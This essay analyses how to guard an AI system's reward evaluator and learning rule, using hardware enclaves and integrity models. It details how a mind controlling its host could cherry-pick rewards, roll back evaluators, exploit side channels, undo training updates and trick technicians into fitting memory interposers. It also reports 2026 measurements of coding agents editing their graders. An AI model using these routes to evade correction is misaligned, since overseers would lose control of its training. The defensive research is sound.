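Page permissions and hypervisors protect the reward code only while the mind does not control the software that enforces them. A secure enclave, also called a *trusted execution environment*, relies on hardware instead. If the evaluator ran in one, a mind that took over the operating system would, in principle, still be unable to rewrite the reward code.

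### How an enclave works

One widely used design is SEV-SNP, from the processor maker AMD. It protects a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, from the hypervisor that runs it. Ordinarily, a hypervisor can read and change everything in its virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how the hardware prevents this. A small security processor on the chip generates a random key for each virtual machine, and the memory controller uses it to encrypt data leaving the chip and decrypt data coming back. The hypervisor never gets the key, so it can copy the evaluator's encrypted memory but cannot decrypt it.

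Encryption alone does not stop tampering. The hypervisor decides which physical page holds each page of the virtual machine's memory, so it could swap two encrypted pages or restore an old one without decrypting anything. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table that records the owner of each physical page. The hardware checks this table when software accesses memory, so a swapped page causes a fault instead of a wrong result.

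When the virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes the machine's initial contents. The processor can later sign a report of this hash with a key that comes from fuses in the chip, and the owners can check the report by remote attestation.

An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, so it needs a safe way to store data on a disk that the host controls. The usual method is *sealing*. *I Can't Escape Myself*, by Andrade, Silva and Correia, explains that an enclave in Intel's SGX encrypts the data with a key bound to the processor and to either the enclave's measurement or its author's public key. If a reward evaluator seals its records to its measurement, a corrected version will have a different measurement and be unable to open them. If it seals them to the author's key, the corrected version can open them, but so can older versions that the owners signed before they found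 the mistake, unless a version check blocks them.

### Processes, virtual machines and graphics processors

SGX protects part of a single process. According to *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016), its aim is to keep a computation confidential and intact even if the computer's kernel and hypervisor are both malicious. The only software the owners have to trust is the code in the enclave and a few components from Intel. This suits a small evaluator, such as one that counts diamonds in a goal area. But the enclave has no operating system of its own, so it relies on the host for files and network connections.

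A *confidential virtual machine* puts a whole operating system inside the boundary. SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX work this way, and existing software runs on them with few changes, but the trusted computing base is much larger. If the evaluator runs on Linux, that base includes millions of lines of kernel code, and Asad and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit a bug in that kernel just as on any other machine.

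A large reward model also needs graphics processors, which have separate memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) examined NVIDIA's H100, which works with an enclave on the main processor and encrypts everything that passes between the two. The H100's own memory is unencrypted, and data sent directly between H100s is unprotected. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote verifier checks the virtual machine and the graphics processor, and how the graphics processor releases its session keys only after both pass.

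*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that on Blackwell systems shared by several customers, a customer cannot yet attest the program that manages the links between graphics processors, or its routing tables. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) call NVIDIA's design proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Owners who run a reward model this way have to trust NVIDIA as well as Intel or AMD.

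### The mind as the host

According to Asad and colleagues, a hostile hypervisor under SEV-SNP's threat model can read and write host memory, change the page tables, inject interrupts, control the devices the virtual machine uses, and pause or copy the virtual machine at will. A mind that had taken over its own kernel and hypervisor would have the same powers. SEV-SNP therefore seems to fit the problem unusually well, with the mind treated as the hostile host and the evaluator running in the enclave.

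With an enclave, the owners could also let the mind improve the host's kernel, because the enclave does not depend on that kernel to keep its memory intact. A reference monitor does depend on the kernel and scheduler, so a mind guarded by one must not edit them.

Suppose the owners have attested the evaluator and then sent it a private signing key over an encrypted connection. The learning rule has the matching public key and runs in a second enclave, because a mind that controlled the learning rule could ignore the rewards.

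1. A sensor records that a diamond has entered the goal area. It gives the record, e, the next number in sequence, signs it and sends it to the host.
2. The host passes e to the evaluator. The mind can read the record on the way, but any change would invalidate the signature.
3. The evaluator checks the signature and the number, and computes a reward of 0.7.
4. It raises its own counter from 500 to 501 and signs the message (501, H(e), 0.7), where H(e) is the hash of the record.
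5. The host delivers the signed message to the learning rule.
6. The learning rule checks the signature, checks that 501 follows the last number it accepted, and checks that H(e) matches the event it is about to learn from. Then it applies the reward.

If the mind changes 0.7 to 1, the signature no longer matches. If it resends an old reward of 1, the counter is wrong. If it attaches a high reward to a different event, the hash doesn't match that event.

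The counter also prevents the mind from delivering only the high rewards. Suppose the next four rewards are 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.575. By dropping the two below 0.5, the mind would raise the average to 0.85 without forging anything. With the counter, the learning rule can detect that a reward is missing and stop until it arrives.

### The mind inside the enclave

The owners could instead put the mind in the enclave and leave the evaluator outside. This protects the mind from the host. On a Blackwell system, the enclave would shield the model's parameters and intermediate calculations, so an intruder could not steal the mind or alter it undetected.

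Putting the mind in the enclave, rather than the evaluator, does little to protect the reward code. Enclave hardware keeps the host out of the enclave, but the evaluator would still depend on the hypervisor's ordinary restrictions to keep the mind out of the host. The owners could still switch the mind off, but they would have trouble monitoring it, since a monitoring program on the host could read only encrypted memory. Attestation would not make up for this, because the launch measurement describes the mind before it began to edit itself.

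The owners could also run the mind and the evaluator in separate enclaves, which protects both from an outside intruder. SEV-SNP also supports privilege levels within one virtual machine, so the owners could put the evaluator at a higher level than the mind's operating system. The two would then share an enclave, and, as with the boundary between a process and a kernel, the software at the higher level would have to be free of exploitable bugs.

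### Withheld service and dishonest answers

SEV-SNP does not guarantee that the protected program will run, a property called *availability*. Asad and colleagues point out that no design can enforce this against someone who controls the power switch. A mind that is the host can deny the evaluator processor time or shut it down whenever a low score seems likely. The sensor's sequence numbers help detect this, because an event that never receives a reward leaves a gap even if the evaluator never saw it.

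The usual defense against missing rewards is to keep spare evaluators on machines that other people run. The learning rule must also have a policy for rewards that still don't arrive. If it waits for them, any fault stops training. If it treats them as the lowest possible score, the mind gains nothing by withholding them, but an ordinary power cut would punish good behavior.

A host can also respond to requests with false answers. Checkoway and Shacham (2013), in *Iago Attacks*, named this weakness after the character who ruins Othello with lies. They showed that a malicious kernel could make a protected process undermine its own security through a chosen sequence of integer replies to its requests. For example, an evaluator might ask for unused memory and receive the address of memory it is already using. When it stores its next result there, it overwrites its own data, without the kernel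 ever touching the enclave.

*SGX-LKL* (2019) notes that requests to the host can also leak information. Their contents may include secrets, and the mere presence or absence of a request can reveal what the program is doing.

Engineers defend against Iago attacks by moving operating system functions into the enclave and checking every answer that must still come from outside. The checks take a lot of work. *BesFS* (Shinde, 2018) presents a proof that one file interface is safe from such attacks, but the proof needed 118 lemmas and 3,676 lines of computer-checked reasoning, and files are only one of the services that programs request.

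A confidential virtual machine contains its own kernel, so fewer requests leave the enclave, but that kernel still relies on some information from the host about the hardware. The 2025 attack BadAML exploited this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that the host supplies tables describing the machine, and that these contain small programs the protected kernel runs with access to its private memory. A mind could use these programs to get its own code into the evaluator unless attestation covered the tables. Intel's TDX can measure them if the operator configures it correctly.

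An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by requesting almost nothing. It could reserve all its memory at the start, use no files, and exchange only fixed-length messages with the outside. Rewriting a large reward model this way would take a lot of work, but it would be easy for a simple reward function.

### Old state after a restart

Sealing keeps stored data secret and lets the evaluator detect changes to it, but an old sealed file still passes this check. In a *rollback attack*, the host stops the evaluator and restarts it with an old file, such as last week's. The evaluator cannot determine from the file alone that a newer one exists.

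The evaluator might then lose its record of which diamonds it had already counted and reward the mind for them again. The learning rule's counter would catch some of these repeated rewards, since the restored evaluator would reissue numbers that the learning rule had already accepted.

It would not catch a mind that rolled the evaluator back by a single step. Suppose the evaluator's scores have a random element, as they would if it sampled a few test cases each time. The mind has the evaluator score event 501, dislikes the result, restores the state from just before and tries again. Every attempt produces a valid message numbered 501, and the mind delivers only the best. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of k attempts is

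k / (k + 1).

One attempt gives 0.5 on average, and ten give about 0.91. Running several copies of the evaluator from the same sealed file would have the same effect without restarts.

The standard defence is a counter that the host cannot turn back, kept in separate hardware or on a remote server. Before signing a reward numbered 501, the evaluator advances the counter to 501. Waiting for the counter to confirm each update slows the evaluator. If each confirmation takes 10 milliseconds, it can issue at most 100 rewards a second. The counter can also lock out an evaluator that nobody has tampered with. If the power fails after the counter advances but before the evaluator saves its state, the newest saved state looks old, and the owners have to fix the mismatch by hand.

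For retries, a lower-overhead remedy is to derive the evaluator's random choices from the event's hash and a secret key, so that scoring the same event again gives the same result.

SEV-SNP is supposed to detect old data in the memory of a running virtual machine, but the CacheWarp attack exploited a faulty processor instruction to let the host roll back parts of the machine's state (mentioned in Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). AMD has since issued updates for this and related flaws.

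### Side channels

A *side channel* reveals information through a program's effects on the machine, such as how long it runs or which memory it uses. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 hidden tests, each taking one second, and stops at the first failure. If it returns a low score after seven seconds, the mind can infer that test 7 failed and work on that test alone.

AMD's *TDXRay* summarizes research in which a host traced the memory accesses of Intel TDX machines by page and by cache line (typically 64 bytes). AMD regards such side channels as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

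A leak from most enclaves compromises privacy, but in this design it also compromises the integrity of the reward. If the mind learned the evaluator's signing key, it could sign a reward of 1 for anything it did, with the correct counter and hash, and every check would succeed.

AMD's *SNPeek*, a reply to another team's research, recommends *constant-time* code, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. The evaluator with 20 tests would have to run all of them every time, so even an obvious failure would take 20 seconds to evaluate. AMD's Zen 5 processors add two hardware defences that older machines lack, one that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor and one that hides performance measurements.

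### Breaking the enclave from software

All of these weaknesses fall outside the guarantees enclaves are meant to provide. Some attacks have broken those guarantees. When the mind is the host, the most worrying are those that need only software.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates an attack on AMD's protected virtual machines by someone who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware but has no physical access. By interfering with how AMD's chip routes memory traffic, the attacker can read and write anything in a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack worked every time. AMD acknowledged the flaw after the researchers reported it in August 2025. On a vulnerable machine, a mind with the same control could rewrite the reward code and then forge a report showing that nothing had changed.

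Shen and Qin attacked the keys behind attestation on AMD's Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. Each chip holds a secret root seed, and the firmware receives only a value that the chip derives from it by repeated hashing. In simplified form,

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ),

where v is the firmware version. Version 10 receives s₁₀. It can hash this to get s₉, but it can't work backwards to s₁₁, so an attacker who breaks old firmware should be unable to pose as new firmware. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed using software alone, which gave them the keys for every version. An update cannot restore trust in such a chip, because its reports could be forgeries whatever version they name.

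AMD's reviewer saw no need for action because the attack depended on an earlier flaw that AMD had already disclosed. Shen and Qin note that the earlier flaw is in permanent memory on the chip, which nobody can update. Disclosing the flaw therefore doesn't protect people with Milan processors.

Both attacks require the ability to rewrite the motherboard's firmware. Owners could prevent the mind from doing this by locking the firmware and keeping the server's maintenance controller on a network the mind cannot reach. This is sensible, but it gives up the idea that the mind could safely control the entire host.

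### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In September and October 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that defeated the enclaves on current servers using only brief physical access and cheap equipment. Each attack used an *interposer*, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory | Enclaves affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
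| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, let researchers corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents, The Hacker News reports. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* explains that WireTap extracted the key used to attest that SGX enclaves are genuine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, this took under 45 minutes, and the researchers could then forge reports that Intel's own verification software accepted.

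In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended this to DDR5, the memory in the newest servers. They built their equipment from second-hand parts, though earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with the highest trust status, "UpToDate", and could then sign reports for programs running outside any enclave. They also made an unprotected workload pass NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer.

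The AMD result is the most direct threat to the design described here. Researchers extracted a signing key from a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, even though the signing code was constant-time and the processor was hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor. The same attack would expose an evaluator's reward-signing key.

The attacks share a cause. Server enclaves encrypt memory so that

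ciphertext = E(key, address, data),

with nothing in the formula that changes over time. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so repetitions reveal information, and an old ciphertext remains valid if someone puts it back. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers mixed in a value that changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to increase the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

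Some Intel servers offer an extra integrity check, a 28-bit code that the processor stores with each line of memory and verifies whenever it reads the line (Intel, 2026). A random change would pass the check about once in 2²⁸, or 268 million, attempts. The check would also catch most Rowhammer flips in the enclave's memory before they could affect a reward. But the code takes up space that the machine would otherwise use for error correction. The inputs that Intel lists for the code also don't include a time or version number, so an old line restored together with its old code should still pass.

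### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research does not change its position, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. AMD had given the same answer to Battering RAM a month earlier. Intel's boundary is not completely clear, because Kodalapura of Intel lists protection against simple physical attacks, including memory probing, among TDX's objectives.

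The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees with the vendors, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is a strong objection for cloud customers, who buy enclaves because they do not want to trust the company that owns the data center. Asad and colleagues concede that customers using SEV-SNP must still trust that company with the hardware, even though they distrust it as the operator of the hypervisor.

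The objection is weaker for reward code, because the attacker is a program and the mind's owners usually also control the building where it runs. It makes sense for them to trust the people around the machine but not the software on it, though this would be a strange position for a cloud customer.

Better hardware is coming, but it is unclear how much better it will be. StorageReview lists "physical and side-channel attack mitigations" among the new features of Venice, AMD's sixth generation of server processors, but researchers will have to test whether these stop an interposer. AMD also sometimes fixes problems it considers out of scope. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a different physical attack, on its security processor, for which the company had been releasing firmware fixes since November 2025. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), however,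 only a change to the encryption hardware would remove the cause of the memory attacks.

Until then, the main defence is to know where the machine is. Ordinary attestation shows that a processor is genuine but not who holds it. A mind with money and an internet connection could pay someone to extract a key from a server in a garage, then use that key to forge reports about its evaluator. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places. This is difficult for a network open to strangers but easy for owners with one evaluator, who can record its processor's identity when they install it.

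### Software-only minds and minds that can reach hardware

The enclave design protects the evaluator from a mind that can act only through software if the processor has no unpatched flaw like the one behind Fabricked, the mind cannot rewrite the firmware, and the evaluator depends on the host for very little. Even then, the mind can stop the evaluator, so the learning rule has to stop whenever the evaluator does.

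Owners who can afford a separate machine for the evaluator may not need an enclave as their main defence. A second computer in a locked room, with one narrow connection to the mind's machine, already denies the mind a host's control over the evaluator and avoids many of the side channels that come from sharing a processor. An enclave on that second computer would still help if the mind broke in over the network and took over the operating system. Enclaves are more valuable where the evaluator must share hardware with the mind, for instance because the reward model needs the same expensive graphics processors.

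*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* observes that integrity improves when independent operators run the same program, because a single honest one can expose a false result, but secrets become less safe with every copy. The owners could run the reward code on Intel and AMD machines with different signing keys, and have the learning rule accept a reward only if the two scores agree. The mind would then have to break both to fake a reward, although TEE.fail affected both companies' processors. Hidden test cases would be less safe, because they would be in two places instead of one.

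A trusted execution environment protects the evaluator less well once the mind can act on its own hardware, which it could do without a body. Schneier's post quotes a report that TEE.fail takes about three minutes and requires both a compromised kernel and a hardware device called an interposer. A mind that already controlled the host would control the kernel, so it would need only a person to fit the interposer. KU Leuven mentions data-center maintenance staff as one way an attacker could gain access. A mind that scheduled repairs, ordered replacement parts or wrote the technicians' instructions could get someone to install an interposer without knowing what it was.

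## What the evaluator reads and what its reward changes

Even a perfect enclave around the evaluator would leave much of the reward path outside it. The mind helps produce the evidence that the evaluator scores, and the score has no effect until a learning rule uses it to change the mind. The owners therefore have to decide how much besides the reward code they must protect.

### Biba's integrity levels

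Most military research on computer security in the 1970s was about keeping secrets. K. J. Biba studied how to keep untrustworthy information from corrupting trustworthy information, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba's model gives every program and every object an *integrity level*, which is higher the more damage an unauthorized change could do. Write L(x) for the level of x. The strictest of the policies in the report has three rules:

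- A program s may read an object o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).
- It may modify o only if L(o) ≤ L(s).
- It may call on another program s′ only if L(s′) ≤ L(s).

No program may read from a lower level or write to a higher one. If s reads o₁ and then writes to o₂, then L(o₂) ≤ L(s) ≤ L(o₁). The same is true of every later step, so information can never move to a higher level, however many programs pass it along. This would block the path that the take-grant proof left open, in which the mind's text could still reach the reward code through an updater.

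Unfortunately, enforcing Biba's rules would also stop the evaluator from working. Suppose the mind is at level 1, and the evaluator and reward code are at level 2. The mind cannot write to the reward code, and the evaluator may pass a reward down to the mind. But the evaluator may not read a record of what the mind has done, because the mind can write to that record, which puts the record at level 1. The third rule even forbids the mind from sending proposals to the update monitor.

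The report also describes two looser policies. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The evaluator would fall to level 1 with its first piece of evidence and could no longer write to a level 2 register that held the reward. Its level would stay there until someone restarted it, so the owners would need a fresh evaluator for every score. Under the *ring* policy, a program keeps its level whatever it reads, but it has to check for itself that the information is sound. An evaluator needs to keep its level while reading less trustworthy evidence, so its safety depends on those checks.

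Purdue University's *Access Control*, a set of lecture notes on Biba's model, explains why rules about reading and writing cannot guarantee integrity on their own. A program can introduce bad data without reading anything, whereas it cannot leak a secret it has never read. Integrity therefore always requires some trust in the programs themselves.

Biba points out that a file's full name includes the directories that contain it, so renaming one of them could lead a program to a different file. Every directory on the path therefore needs at least the file's integrity level. Similarly, a setting that determines which reward code the evaluator loads needs as much protection as the code.

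### Checked procedures for untrusted evidence

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson described a way to accept untrusted data safely. They took their model from accounting. Important records are *constrained data*, which only certified procedures may change. Everything else, including whatever a user types, is *unconstrained data*. A procedure that accepts unconstrained data must either turn each possible input into a valid record or reject it.

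For a mind that moves diamonds, such a procedure could work as follows:

1. It copies an entry from the mind's log, which names a diamond, a place and a time.
2. It rejects the entry unless the diamond is on the owners' list, the place is inside the room and the time is later than that of the previous entry.
3. It looks for a matching observation from a camera whose records the mind cannot edit.
4. It adds the accepted entry to a list that nobody can erase, and the evaluator reads only this list.

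One small program now reads at the mind's level in place of the evaluator, and people can inspect that program line by line. The same arrangement would have stopped Eurisko's H59 from adding its own name to the credit records.

Clark and Wilson also required *separation of duty*. In a well-run company, the employee who orders goods does not also record their arrival or approve the payment. Similarly, whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. A mind could therefore submit evidence of its work but not certify the program that checks that evidence.

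The difficult requirement is that the procedure must handle every possible input correctly. This is feasible for a log entry with three fields. But when a neural reward model directly scores an essay, a video or a computer program, the model itself is the procedure that needs certifying, and nobody can certify how its billions of parameters will respond to every input. A filter could limit the length and format, but the parts most likely to fool the reward model would still pass through.

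Valid records can also be false. Clark and Wilson distinguished between records that agree with one another and records that agree with the world, since a company's books may balance while its warehouse is empty. They noted that computers usually have no sensors to check the world directly, so companies send auditors to count the stock. An evaluator can have sensors, but then it depends on their readings being accurate.

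### Signed readings and data feeds

A signature on a sensor's reading, as in the enclave design, shows that nobody has altered the reading since a holder of the key signed it. A signed thermometer reading can still misrepresent the room's temperature if the thermometer is inaccurate, has been moved to another room or has a lamp next to it.

Information from websites needs an extra step because the usual encryption for web traffic protects a page only in transit. The site does not sign the page, so the program that requested it cannot later prove to anyone else what it received. *Town Crier* (Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2016) solved this with an Intel SGX enclave that supplied data to *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that pay out money automatically. For example, a flight insurance contract depends on whether a flight was late. The enclave opens the encrypted connection itself,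 extracts the one fact that the contract needs and signs it. The host carries the traffic but cannot read or change it.

An evaluator could use the same design to learn about events outside its building. It would have the weaknesses of enclaves, including misleading replies from a hostile host, and it would still have to trust the website. Suppose a mind runs an online shop and its reward is the average customer rating. The mind could pay for favourable reviews, a company practice that Yampolskiy lists among everyday behaviours similar to wireheading. The enclave would then sign an inflated rating, and every check would succeed. In Biba's terms, a signature preserves the integrity of information in transit but cannot raise it above that of the source.

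Town Crier could also query several sites and take the majority answer. If each of three sites is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7%. This is a good defence against ordinary errors. It is much weaker against a mind that can influence all three sites, or when two of them copy their figures from the third.

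### When the evaluator reads the mind's concepts

A mind may also control the scene in front of a working sensor. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the rat that pressed a lever for electric current with an agent that has a *delusion box*, a hypothetical device for changing what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau, who invented the box, had shown that reinforcement learners would choose to use it. Hibbard's remedy is to score the agent's model of the world instead of its observations, much like the remedy for the fake diamonds. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), proves that one such agent in a simple environment would not manipulate its observations. The model has to be accurate, though, which Hibbard illustrates with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

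This remedy seriously weakens security, because the evaluator must now read the mind's own concepts, which the mind can edit. Suppose the evaluator reads one artificial neuron that responds to diamonds in the goal area, and uses its activity as the reward. When the activity is 0.4, the mind multiplies the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 2.5 and divides its outgoing weights by 2.5. In a common type of neural network, these changes cancel out, so the mind perceives and does exactly what it did before. But the reward rises from 0.4 to 1, even though the reward code has not changed.

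*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes two ways an agent can tamper with its own motivation. In *motivation hacking*, the agent deliberately changes the system that assigns value. In *representation hacking*, it deliberately changes its picture of the world so that its goals appear to be met. For example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate them instead of looking after real ones. Write protection on the reward code can prevent the most direct kind of motivation hacking. It doesn't prevent representation hacking, and the agent's concepts can't be write-protected in the same way because a mind has to change them to learn.

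Ordinary learning can cause the same trouble without any intent. A mind told to protect pets might gradually come to count cows as pets. In a more extreme case, what the reward refers to may disappear from the mind's model. An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its *ontology*, its model of what exists, and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one (de Blanc, 2011, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*). For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learned quantum physics, its new model might not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

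De Blanc's proposed solution is to translate each new state back into the old ontology. If U scores the old states and φ (phi) translates a new state into an old one, then the score of a new state x is

U(φ(x)).

In the paper's test, an agent believes its corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. A computer searched for the translation that made the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. The best result after ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors and treated the new middle position as a roughly even mixture of the two old middle ones. The translated goal gave 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as hoped. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

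The translation now helps determine the reward, so it needs the same protection as the reward code. A mind that could choose φ freely could translate all five positions as "right-hand end" and score 1 wherever it stood, without changing the hash of U. De Blanc's search would reject that translation, because the translation would predict seeing the end of the corridor from every position. But the search compares two models with each other, so the owners would also have to make sure that the mind's new model still predicted readings from sensors the mind could not alter.

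The owners could instead freeze a copy of the mind's concepts inside the evaluator. The mind could no longer change what the copy meant, but the copy would never learn. Herd and colleagues describe a similar dilemma. Fixed goals resist deliberate tampering but become unreliable as the agent's concepts change. Goals that spread by association, as people's seem to, adapt better to new concepts but are easier to hack. For a mind that may attack its evaluator, the better choice seems to be a frozen copy that the owners periodically replace after testing the new one. Each replacement still gives the mind a chance to influence what the owners install.

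### Protecting the learning rule and the parameters

A correct reward still has to change the mind. One common type of learning rule adjusts each parameter θ like this:

new θ = θ + α × R × g.

R is the reward, α is the learning rate, and g measures how strongly increasing θ would favour the action the mind just took. A positive reward makes that action more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

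Suppose the mind pushes a rock into the goal area and the evaluator correctly returns R = −1. With θ = 2, α = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the update should lower θ to 1.95. A mind that could edit the learning rule could replace R with 1, or have the rule calculate g for an action the mind never took. If the owners protected the learning rule, the mind could let the update run and then reset θ to 2. If they also protected the parameters, the mind might still start a copy of itself saved before the update.

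| What the owners protect | What else they must trust | What the mind may still edit | How it could still avoid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Evaluator and its host | Everything else | Replace the learning rule |
| Learning rule as well | Training software and its record of the mind's actions | Its parameters, notes and tools | Undo each update |
| Parameters as well | Every program that stores, loads or changes them | Its notes and tools | Run an old copy, or follow notes that counteract the training |
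| Notes and tools as well | Nearly the whole system | Nothing without approval | Choose actions that teach it little |

Moving down the table greatly enlarges the trusted computing base. The software that trains a large neural network, with its numerical libraries and graphics drivers, is far bigger than seL4's 10,000 lines. The training software also breaks Biba's rule against reading from a lower level, because it needs a record of the mind's actions to calculate g. That record therefore needs its own checked procedure.

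Parameters are also harder to protect than reward code because they are supposed to change. Read-only memory would stop all learning, and a fixed list of approved hashes would be out of date after one update. The learning rule could sign a record of each update, containing hashes of the old parameters, the rewards it used and the new parameters. The machine that runs the mind would then load only the new parameters listed in the latest record, which would also block old copies on that machine. If updates came once a minute and each check took seven seconds, as for the 14 GB reward model, checking would take about 12% of the time.

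A larger drawback is that the mind can no longer do much to edit itself. Biba counted self-modifying code as an internal threat and left it to program verification, because access rules that let a program make good changes also let it make bad ones. The owners could let the mind propose new parameters, as it proposes corrections to its reward code, but a list of 7 billion numbers is far harder to review than a few lines about counting diamonds. No known procedure could certify every list the mind might submit, and tests would catch only the faults the owners thought to test for.

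A mind that can undo every update can ignore even a perfectly protected evaluator. Protecting both the learning rule and the parameters is therefore worth the drawbacks, unless the mind has to rewrite its own parameters, in which case its owners cannot rely on reward alone to correct it. With both protected, the mind could still use notes and tools that its owners can read and delete. It would also keep some influence over its training, because this kind of learning rule strengthens or weakens only the actions the mind tries.

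### The brain's protected reward circuits

Animals face a similar problem, and evolution may have partly solved it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which begins life with little useful knowledge, and a *steering subsystem*, which contains innate drives and sends out rewards. Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the human brain. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the steering subsystem as a relatively static set of rules from evolution that can change somewhat. The theory simplifies the brain, but it is a useful comparison because it separates the reward code from most of the mind.

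On this account, learned circuits cannot rewrite the innate ones. For example, a person who decides to diet cannot simply decide to stop feeling hungry. The steering subsystem also does its own sensory processing. In mice, an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird of prey, triggers an escape through circuits in the brainstem. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have connected this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and genes could not specify in advance which of its cells would come to represent birds. An evaluator with its own simple sensors would likewise not depend on the mind's concepts.

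Such circuits, however, cannot recognize debt, school grades or soy sauce. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors connect these concepts to the steering subsystem, which trains the predictors with its own signals. If someone expects a cake to taste sweet and it tastes bitter, the signal from the tongue corrects the prediction. An artificial evaluator could combine a learned translation with a few simple measurements in the same way, but only for concepts that eventually affect something it can measure.

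Drugs and electrodes bypass the brain's protection because they can produce or imitate a reward signal without first changing the circuits that determine what is rewarded, much as a program might overwrite the stored reward without changing the reward code. People found these methods by using their learned knowledge to act on the outside world, so a barrier inside the brain could not stop them.

Most people who know about such drugs still do not seek them out. Hibbard says he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because he judges the prospect by what he cares about now, including his health and his wife. Herd and colleagues are less confident in this defence. They suggest that people come to value the general idea of a new pleasure, so even their present motives may favour trying one.

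The forum discussion *AGI and Wireheading* argues that wireheading becomes much more attractive after the first experience. Before it, the attraction is weak and indirect, and concern for one's family can outweigh it. Afterwards, the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in learning from reward, associate the thought of doing it again with an exceptionally high reward and keep promoting that thought. If artificial minds learn in a similar way, a single failure of the boundary could teach a mind to look for more.

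A software mind would also lack some of the brain's natural limits. Herd and colleagues point out that existing drugs do not keep providing the same rewards over the long term, but an agent that could modify its reward system would have the equivalent of a drug without that drawback. The brain's layout is another limit, because a nerve cell can affect only the cells its connections and chemical signals reach. A program can use the same instruction to write to any address the hardware allows.

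## Measured results from AI agents that could reach their graders

Human researchers carried out most of the real attacks described so far, and the minds that attacked their own reward code were mostly hypothetical or very simple. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs to carry out tasks, now provide more direct evidence. Researchers score them with a *grader*, an evaluator that typically runs the agent's program and checks the results. An agent that can reach its grader may edit the tests, read the expected answers or write its own score. Three studies from 2026 measured how often such attacks work and which kinds of separation prevent them.

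### RewardHackingAgents and the locked evaluator

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) tested agents assigned to improve machine-learning programs. Each agent received a fresh folder with a training script, an evaluation script and the data, and proposed edits to raise the score on a set of test examples. The programs predicted credit risk, classified small images or judged the sentiment of sentences.

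An agent could cheat by *tampering* (editing the evaluation script) or by *leakage* (letting the training script read the test data). Atinafu and Cohen compared four access regimes. They first ran a scripted attacker that always tried both methods, 120 times per regime with each of two language models. They then ran agents asked only to improve the score, 240 times per regime with each model.

| Regime | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Unprompted tampering succeeded |
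|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data closed to training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both restrictions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each restriction stopped one method and had no effect on the other. The unprompted agents never tried leakage. Locking the evaluator increased their median running time by 25–31%. Applying both restrictions to a control agent that made no changes added only about 2%.

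Under "locking", agents could still edit the evaluation script in their folder, but the score came from an untouched copy outside it, so the edits had no effect. The zeros for tampering therefore follow from the design and don't show that agents tried to find a way around the lock and failed. The threat model excludes side channels and attacks on the operating system.

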